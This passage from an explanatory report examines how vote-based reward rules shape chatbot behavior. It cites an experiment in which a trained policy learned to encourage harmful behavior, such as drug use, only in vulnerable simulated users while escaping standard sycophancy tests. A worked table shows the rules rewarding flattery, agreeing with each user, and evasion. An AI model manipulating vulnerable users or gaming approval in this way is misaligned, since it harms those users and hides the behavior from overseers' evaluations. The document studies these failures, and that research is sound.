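In a third setting, people asked for help with problems such as drug use. The researchers made only 2% of the users vulnerable, giving them backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. These users approved when the chatbot encouraged harmful behavior, while the others preferred sound advice. The policy learned to encourage harmful behavior in the vulnerable users and to give the rest appropriate advice.

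A very large majority of good votes didn't prevent this, because the policy could distinguish the two groups and behave differently with each. A majority outweighs a minority only when both are judging the same behavior. The harmful replies were also hard to detect, since the trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Using a language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

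Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward these replies, and they acknowledge that parts of the setup are unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what a policy can learn from such votes, but not how often real people cast them.

### What each rule would teach

A worked example shows how the choice of rule could affect replies to a contested question. Suppose 1,000 people ask it, 600 from camp 1 and 400 from camp 2. A reply that takes a side gets a vote from 40% of readers in each camp, with 95% approval in the camp it favors and 5% in the other. An evasive reply gets 65% approval in both camps, but only 10% of readers vote. The table compares three policies:

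| Reward | Always side with camp 1 | Avoid the question | Agree with each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | 72 | 30 | 360 |
| Approvals per reader | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Approval share | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Lowest group share for each reply | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Bridging score | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

If the policy can identify which camp a user belongs to, the first three rules reward agreeing with each user. If it can't, the net score and approvals per reader reward siding with the larger camp, because taking a side attracts more votes. The approval share rewards evasion until the policy's confidence about the user's camp reaches about two-thirds, and rewards agreeing with the user above that level.

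The last two rules favor evasion even when the user's camp is obvious, but only if the reward model predicts how both camps would rate the same reply. If each camp's average under MaxMin-RLHF came only from its own conversations, agreeing with each user would score 0.95 in both camps and win again.

The evidence for these and related predictions is uneven:

| Reward | What a policy would probably learn | Status |
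|---|---|---|
| Net score, approvals per reader | Attention-seeking | Inferred; the love experiment measured a mild form |
| Approval share, user's views visible | Agreement and flattery | Measured with simulated users; consistent with the GPT-4o update |
| Approval share, user's views hidden | Avoidance of contested questions | Inferred |
| Pessimistic rewards, penalties for disagreement | Safe blandness | Inferred |
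| Lowest group share, group vetoes | Avoidance of anything a group dislikes | Inferred |
| Bridging score | Wording that suits both camps, or evasion | Inferred |

The 65% approval for evasion is an assumption, and real users may approve of it much less often. The love reward penalized refusals, and the chatbot refused 13.8% of harmless requests with the lower love weight and 14.6% with the higher one, down from 14.9%. A reward based on approval may therefore discourage outright refusals while still favoring vague answers.

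The closest evidence on how models word statements for both camps comes from Bakker and colleagues' experiment with consensus statements, although they did not train a policy on a bridging score. People whose opinions the model hadn't seen agreed with the statements less than everyone else did. This suggests the statements weren't merely bland, since bland statements should have pleased both groups about equally.
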